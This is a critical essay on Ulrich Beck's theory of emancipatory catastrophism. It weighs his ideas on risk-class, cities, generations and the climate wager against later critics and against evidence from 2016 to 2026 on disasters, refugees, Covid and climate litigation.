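In *Risk Society* Beck had written that poverty is hierarchical but smog is democratic. Beck (2013) returned to this slogan when he replied to the sociologist Dean Curran, who had argued that the growing production of risks makes class more important. Curran reasoned that people with money can move to higher ground or cleaner air, while those without it have to live where the danger is. If floods become worse while incomes stay the same, the same difference in income leads to a greater difference in safety.

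Beck took up the idea of "risk-class", which combines people's class with their exposure to danger. Curran (2018), in *Beck's creative challenge to class analysis*, describes this as a move from rejecting class to discovering risk-class. Beck presented it as less of a retreat, writing that "class" was "too soft" a word for the new inequalities because Marx, Weber and Pierre Bourdieu had all studied the distribution of goods but not of bads. In the magazine essay, he added an "anthropocene class" for the inequalities that rising seas create. He did not say how researchers should rank rich people with high exposure against poor people with low exposure, such as the owner of an insured beach house and a poor family on a hill.

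The book's example is the New York waterfront, where, according to Curto, experts expect floods to spread chemicals from industrial sites. Local environmental justice campaigners began pressing the city about this danger in 2010, two years before Hurricane Sandy flooded much of the shore. They anticipated the danger before the disaster, as Beck's theory requires, though they acted deliberately.

People can object to a risk only once somebody has recognized it. Beck used the phrase "relations of definition", modelled on Marx's relations of production, for the rules that determine who decides what is dangerous, what counts as proof, who has to supply it and who pays compensation. If a villager has to prove that a particular factory caused her illness, the factory will usually win. Curto gives nuclear power as an example of what Beck called the "politics of invisibility", because the same institutions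 produce and assess the risk.

Beck expected the media to break this control. He wrote that global risks are invisible until images show them, and that the images, not the risks themselves, set off the anthropological shock. Mythen finds this "a tad mechanical". He notes that a few owners control much of the news, and that outsiders manipulated social media during the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's campaign. The objection is strong because it applies Beck's own idea to the media. Owners and platforms also help define what counts as a risk, and they can make an imaginary danger as visible as a real one.

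### United Cities

Because nation-states kept failing at climate conferences, Beck looked for another actor that could make binding decisions. Social movements can change how people see a problem but cannot pass laws, whereas cities can make rules. Beck thought city leaders also had good reasons to act on the climate, since residents see the damage and reward a mayor who responds to it. He wrote that people should look to the "United Cities" as well as the United Nations.

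He also thought that such cities form a new kind of community. In a passage that Carrigan (2020) highlights in *Beck on two forms of social integration*, Beck argued that conflicts over crises and threats can create communities, as shared values can. Carrigan compares the view Beck rejected, that communities need shared values, to Émile Durkheim's. He compares Beck's view to the philosopher John Dewey's account of a public, which forms when people realize that the same problem affects them. Two port cities with little else in common might work together on sea walls for this reason.

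Beck overestimated how freely cities can act. New York's charge on cars entering lower Manhattan needed federal approval and a state law, which the legislature passed in 2019. The governor suspended the plan in June 2024. The charge began in January 2025, and the next month the Trump administration tried to withdraw the federal approval. Beck's account of urban politics was also selective. He cited Zurich, where a left-green coalition governed and conservatives had little chance of returning to power, but many large cities elect conservatives.

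A deeper problem is that mayors do not answer to the foreigners whom their decisions harm, which was Beck's complaint about nation-states. A city that cuts its own emissions by importing steel and cement moves the bads out of sight, and the people who live near the foreign factories cannot vote in its elections.

### Global risk generations

Beck's last chapter builds on the sociologist Karl Mannheim, whose 1928 essay on generations Beck had discussed in the final part of his 2015 article. Mannheim argued that being born in the same year gives people only a common location in history. They become a generation in a fuller sense when they share in the events and problems of their time, though they may respond to these in opposite ways. He distinguished, for example, between romantic conservatives and liberal rationalists among young Germans of the early nineteenth century. He also borrowed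 the art historian Wilhelm Pinder's idea that people alive at the same moment do not all live in the same time, because each age group brings its own past to that moment.

Beck changed Mannheim's theory of generations in two ways. Mannheim had looked at generations within a national history, but Beck argued that global risk now gives young people everywhere a common problem. He also thought a dystopia could move them to act, as Mannheim thought a utopia did. Beck expected these generations to be even more divided than Mannheim's, and named the Arab Spring, jobless young people in southern Europe and home-grown fundamentalists as examples. He thought they were held together by all having to think about a threat to human existence.

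The book is more enthusiastic. Beck wrote that the young now teach the old, who woke up one morning, like Kafka's Samsa, as insects called the "digital illiterate". Curto reports that he also called the old Neanderthals and the young *Homo cosmopoliticus*. Mythen doubts this and warns against treating a generation as all alike. He thinks insecure work, expensive housing and a distracting media culture are at least as likely to make young people withdraw into private life. Many people who worry about the environment do little about it because they lack time or money.

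Beck's essay on digital freedom gives another reason for doubt. He wrote there that the young did not seem to fear control by the system, and that they gave up much of their freedom and privacy by depending on social media. In the last chapter, he saw them as the best hope for change because they were familiar with the same media. Social media may have both effects on the same person, but Beck did not explain why the hopeful effect should be stronger. Mannheim's theory is more cautious, since under it we would expect the same experience to produce both young climate activists and young nationalists.

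### The wager on climate change

The magazine essay and the book's third chapter share the title "How Climate Change Might Save the World". At the end of the essay, Beck adapted Pascal's wager to win over even doubters. He started from the premise that "we do not know if climate change is 'real'" and that a basic uncertainty remains despite substantial evidence, then argued that responding to climate change may improve the world anyway.

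This premise was out of date when Beck wrote it. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the research for governments, put the probability that humans had caused most of the recent warming at 95 per cent or more. In 2021 it called human influence on the warming "unequivocal". Beck supported his premise by saying that nobody can know whether a natural catastrophe results from man-made climate change, but scientists can be sure that humans are warming the planet without knowing whether a given storm would have happened anyway. They can also estimate how much more likely the warming has made such an event. A British team did this as early as 2004, finding that human influence had very probably at least doubled the risk of a heatwave like Europe's in 2003.

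The wager leaves out the cost of acting, which also matters. Suppose that action costs C, has side benefits B, and prevents a loss L that would otherwise occur with probability p. Action is then worthwhile if pL + B is greater than C. Pascal's reward is infinite, so even a tiny probability justifies any finite sacrifice. Climate damage is enormous but finite, so both the probability and the cost matter. A coal miner who loses his job bears part of C, so the argument that believers lose nothing fails for him.

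Beck gave up the strongest part of his case, a high value of p, when he treated the human cause as unknowable, so he had to rely on the side benefits. These included new markets, cooperation between hostile states, more responsible companies and the end of neoliberalism. Many of the people he wanted to persuade would see the last of these as a drawback. Cleaner air would have been a better argument, because burning less coal saves lives whether or not coal also warms the planet.

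## Reception and later evidence, 2016–2026

Reviewers disagreed about whether Beck's book was hopeful. John Fanning, a former advertising executive who reviewed it for the Dublin Review of Books in *That's It, Folks* (2016), found an "apocalyptic" account of helpless governments, insecure work and digital control. He thought it helped explain why so many irresponsible politicians were gaining support. Curto read the book as an argument against pessimism and highlighted Beck's suggestion that climate change "could be made into an antidote to war". CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the European Union's account of Beck's climate project, puts his idea as a question that includes both the hope Curto emphasised and the danger Fanning emphasised: "What is climate change good for (if we survive)?"

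Beck's text supports both readings, since he wrote that climate risk shows humanity a path but that humanity may still choose one that ends in self-destruction. Fanning was wrong to say that Beck died before he could make any proposals, because Beck proposed an alliance of cities and a global right to digital freedom.

The harshest early reader was the climate blogger Hudson (2015), who in *Emancipating who from what* accused Beck of wishful thinking and of relying on the "information deficit model", the belief that people fail to act because they do not know enough. Hudson quoted Beck's passage on carrier groups, which answers this charge, but replied that nobody exists who could do these groups' work. His more serious point was that environmentalists had presented climate change as a chance to renew society since the 1980s, and had lost. If hopeful talk about the danger was already thirty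 years old in 2015, its side effects should have been visible by then, yet the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels had risen by more than half since 1990.

### The word "emancipatory"

Levy (2016), in *Cosmopolitanizing Catastrophism*, proposed replacing Beck's "emancipatory catastrophism" with "cosmopolitan catastrophism". Levy, a sociologist who had worked with Beck, argued that "emancipatory" implies that the outcome will be good and that societies pass through stages to reach it, which is the old idea of progress that Beck was trying to escape. In Levy's version, catastrophes are a regular product of the world economy and connect people in different countries, for better or worse.

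Beck had partly answered the objection in advance, telling his commentators that metamorphosis, unlike social change, has no direction, and that the side effects of bads do not create a better world without political action. The objection therefore applies more to the word than to the theory. But Levy's substitute is less interesting than Beck's thesis, because few people would deny that disasters connect countries, whereas Beck claimed that something good comes of talking about them.

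Levy also added a fourth element, how people picture the future, to Beck's violation, shock and catharsis. The Christian church once promised redemption, and nation-states later promised progress, so most people in each period had one official future to expect. Levy argued that no institution now has a monopoly on the future, and that people have come to see catastrophe as a permanent feature of the world, whereas national histories treated it as an interruption. He drew on his earlier work with Natan Sznaider, who was also close to Beck. They had argued that the memory of the Holocaust spread around the world from the early 1980s and helped form the human rights institutions of the 1990s.

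The past disasters Beck cites can support a theory about anticipation if remembering them changes what people expect and demand. Levy was also more cautious than Beck. He wrote that researchers would have to find out whether and where human rights violations shock people, and he expected the process to provoke "rejection and renationalization" in some places.

A Bulgarian review article, *Климатичните промени и „заблудата на какавидата“* ("Climate change and the 'delusion of the chrysalis'"), praises the book as one of the most meaningful recent attempts at a sociology of climate change. But it makes the related complaint that Beck moves from a sociological question to one about values without noticing. The word "emancipatory" supports this criticism because it implies a value judgment.

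### Eco-cities and vested interests

David Tyfield, who worked on Beck's climate project, studied China, a case that should have supported Beck's theory. China had announced a large number of "eco-cities", many of them joint ventures with Western architects and engineers, and its government spoke of "ecological civilization" and of living in harmony with nature. In *Realizing the Beckian Vision*, Tyfield reported that most of the projects had failed, with the possible exception of one that China built with Singapore in Tianjin. Some sites lay abandoned behind fences. Developers usually sold the finished buildings as luxury homes with some greenery around them. Planners seldom consulted existing residents.

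Tyfield attributed the failures to the interests of those involved. Local governments depended on land sales for revenue, and families bought flats as a safe investment. Western firms needed new markets because building at home was slow, and the Communist Party wanted growth and national prestige without giving up any control. Ecological language suited all of them, so it kept spreading while the projects collapsed. Tyfield thought the official commitment was sincere and that the failures did little to weaken it.

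Beck would have said that a norm can be real even when the institutions around it fail, but that reply is weaker here than elsewhere. In his book, he treats the Chinese party's new way of talking about climate change as a sign that a state can move from seeing itself as isolated to seeing itself as a participant. Tyfield's cases show that a state may talk this way without giving up much. A norm that nobody uses to criticize a failed project is hardly a norm in Beck's sense. Tyfield concluded that looking for evidence for or against emancipatory catastrophism "promises disappointment", and that researchers should first ask who gains power from cosmopolitan language. Tyfield's own research stopped early because the project ended after Beck's death.

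Beck's other remark about China has held up better. In the 2015 article, he pointed to China's renewable energy boom and wrote that Western climate sceptics were acting against their own economic interests. In 2023 alone, China installed more solar capacity than the United States had in total. But industrial policy and fierce price competition produced this boom, so the largest change in the world's energy supply since his death owes more to the "technocratic" approach he criticized than to catharsis.

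Mythen argued that states still govern, and that a capitalist state puts economic growth first and tends to side with the companies that provide it. Breaking the influence of the oil, gas and transport industries would take a plan for restructuring the economy, which Beck did not have. Mythen also said that the leaders of Russia, China and the United States were all reluctant to admit that human activity causes climate change. This was true of Donald Trump but a poor description of Xi Jinping, whose government had joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016.

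Beck's text contains two replies. His "relations of definition" help explain why oil companies spent money casting doubt on climate science. His claim that polluting industries advance the metamorphosis they resist is less useful, because it only means the damage will grow until people respond. It gives no reason to expect that people will respond in time, or that the companies will lose when they do.

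### Nationalism after 2016

Within two years of Beck's death, British voters chose to leave the European Union and Americans elected Trump. Both results seemed plainly to refute his theory that nations revolve around humanity. Beck already had a reply in his example of the Union's opponents, who need their seats in the European Parliament to have any influence.

Later events have weakened the example. The UK Independence Party won more British seats in the European Parliament than any other party in 2014, and used the money and attention this brought to campaign for leaving the Union. The campaign succeeded, and all the British members gave up their seats when the United Kingdom left on 31 January 2020. The Union's opponents had acted across borders, as Beck said they must, but their aim was to restore a national border.

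Beck was closer to the truth about the economic cost of stopping at national borders. Britain's budget watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility, has long assumed that leaving the European Union will make the country about four per cent less productive than if it had stayed. But the expected loss did not lead British politicians to take humanity as their main point of reference. Beck's theory does little to explain why people might prefer a policy that they know makes them poorer.

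Trump is a harder case, because he rejects the standard itself. He took the United States out of the Paris agreement twice, the second time with effect from January 2026, and told the United Nations in September 2025 that climate change was the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". A politician who felt pressure from a new global norm would at least claim that his policy was good for Bangladeshis or later generations, but Trump saw no need to. Beck's warning to Vara that powerful states might use cosmopolitization for their own ends helps somewhat to explain this case. His examples were American surveillance and the euro crisis, in which Germany imposed financial rules on its neighbours in a kind of "accidental imperialism". But the warning fits a state that uses climate policy to dominate others better than one that denies the problem.

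Critics have also asked how researchers could settle such questions. Beck wanted them to study whole communities of risk. This is workable for a chemical plant on a river, but the community at risk from carbon dioxide is the whole human race, now and for centuries to come, and no survey can sample it. Mythen also found Beck's approach circular, because Beck asked readers to change their worldview in order to see that the world is changing. This makes it difficult for a researcher who has not adopted that worldview to check his results. As Blok suggested and Mythen repeated, the practical solution is to test single concepts, such as anthropological shock, on particular events.

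### A photograph and its effects

Mythen and Walklate applied the idea of emancipatory catastrophism to the war in Syria. By 2015 the fighting had driven about 11 million people from their homes. More than two million had gone to Turkey, and only about a tenth of those who left Syria went to Europe, where most governments did little. In September, newspapers around the world printed a photograph of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy who had drowned on the way to Greece. Crowds in German railway stations welcomed refugees with toys and chocolate. David Cameron, whose government had admitted 216 people under its scheme for vulnerable Syrians, agreed to take 20,000 over five years.

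Mythen and Walklate saw an anthropological shock in this, and a sense of moral violation that forced leaders to act, if only out of shame. They also noted its limits, as Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, was openly defending his right to keep Muslims out. On 13 November, terrorists killed 130 people in Paris, and reporters wrongly concluded that the attackers were Syrian refugees because a passport was found near one of them. Several countries tightened their borders soon afterwards. Within about ten weeks, the second shock had undone much of the first one's effect. Mythen and Walklate concluded that metamorphosis can have good and bad results at the same time, which is faithful to Beck but makes the theory compatible with both welcoming refugees and closing borders to them.

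The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues later measured how long the sympathy lasted by tracking donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees. The number of daily donations was more than a hundred times higher in the week after the photograph than in the week before, but most of the increase had gone within about six weeks. In March 2016 the European Union agreed with Turkey to send back people who crossed to the Greek islands. Britain, however, kept Cameron's promise and had resettled 20,000 Syrians by early 2021. The effects of a shock seem to last longest when someone makes a commitment with a number and a date before the public loses interest, and Beck said little about that stage.

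### Disasters, votes and beliefs

Political scientists have better evidence on whether disasters change what people want. In a 2020 study in the *American Political Science Review*, Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger used differences in the timing of Californian wildfires to compare how neighbourhoods voted on costly environmental measures. Support was 5 to 6 percentage points higher among people living within five kilometres of a recent fire, and the effect faded to almost nothing beyond fifteen kilometres. The effect was concentrated in Democratic-voting areas and close to zero in Republican ones.

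This finding only partly supports Beck. A real danger made voters more willing to pay for climate policy, and the researchers measured this by counting votes rather than relying on what people told interviewers. But the effect reached only fifteen kilometres, whereas Beck expected anthropological shocks to create a global horizon. The effect also occurred mainly among people who already believed in climate change.

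A 2022 European study by Roman Hoffmann and colleagues in *Nature Climate Change* provides similar evidence. It combined weather records with opinion surveys from 34 countries and European election results from 28. Unusual heat and dry spells increased both concern about the environment and votes for Green parties, but the effect was weaker in warm Mediterranean regions and in poorer regions, where people were less able to prioritise such concerns. This suggests that catharsis may be weakest in the places that suffer the most damage.

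Survey evidence supports Beck's claim that people have to interpret a disaster before it changes them. In a study published in 2025, Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries and compared their answers with records of extreme weather. Exposure to most kinds of extreme weather did not predict support for climate policies, but believing that climate change had affected such weather did. The study cannot prove that the belief came first, since people who favour climate policy may also be quicker to blame climate change for a storm. Still, the result is what one would expect if carrier groups' interpretations of disasters are decisive.

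There is also some evidence for a global normative horizon. In 2024, Peter Andre and colleagues reported a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine per cent said they would give one per cent of their income every month to fight global warming, and 89 per cent wanted their government to do more. On average, respondents guessed that only 43 per cent of people in their country would give the money. This looks like a case of the unrecognized change that Beck described. But a single survey does not show that the horizon is new, and people may be less willing to give the money than they say.

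None of these studies tests the effect of talking about a coming catastrophe. Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and many colleagues came closest in an experiment published in 2024, which tested eleven ways of encouraging people to act on climate change, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. Frightening information about the consequences of climate change raised people's willingness to share a message about the climate by 12 per cent, more than any other method. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised support for climate policies by 2.6 per cent. None of the methods made people do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several made them do less.

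Talk of bads produced more talk, which Beck might have accepted, since he thought communication about metamorphosis was part of metamorphosis. Goode (2018), in *Emancipatory Catastrophism and the Speculative Imagination*, applied the theory to popular media and noted that the shock may at first be politically debilitating, before people begin to reflect. A short experiment can detect the debilitation but not the reflection, which may take years, though it does count against the idea that a frightening image is enough.

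### The pandemic and the courts

Covid-19 was the nearest thing to a global catastrophe in the decade after Beck's death, and it put everyone at risk. Governments closed their borders, and the rich ones bought most of the early vaccines. In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents and similar rights on Covid products. Its members agreed in June 2022 to a much narrower measure that covered only vaccines. In May 2025, World Health Organization members adopted a pandemic agreement intended to make access fairer next time. They left the crucial rules on sharing viruses and vaccines to a later annex, and the United States stayed out of the agreement.

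If Beck's "cosmopolitan egoism" works anywhere, it should have worked in the COVID-19 pandemic, because new variants soon spread from one country to all the others. It failed because people in rich countries could protect themselves first. The promise of fairness came later, when it required less sacrifice.

The best evidence for Beck since 2016 comes from the courts. In March 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law was partly unconstitutional because it left too much of the reduction in emissions until after 2030, threatening the future freedom of young people. The judges based their ruling on what they expected to happen, four months before floods killed more than 180 people in western Germany. The complainants included people from Bangladesh and Nepal. The court said Germany might have a duty to protect them too, but found that it had not violated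 any such duty.

Other judges have also been more willing to extend states' duties into the future than across borders. On 9 April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had failed to protect its citizens from climate change, in a case brought by an association of older Swiss women. The same day it dismissed a case that six young Portuguese had brought against more than thirty states, partly because a state is not normally legally responsible to people outside its territory for its emissions. That principle is a legal form of what Beck called organized irresponsibility.

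In July 2025 the International Court of Justice went further and advised that states have a duty under international law to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that breaks this duty, it said, may have to compensate those it injures. The opinion is not binding, but at least in principle it gives a farmer whose land has flooded a claim against a distant emitter. It resulted from a deliberate campaign and was not a side effect. Law students in the Pacific islands began the campaign in 2019, Vanuatu's government took it up, and diplomats spent years persuading the UN General Assembly to put the question to the court.
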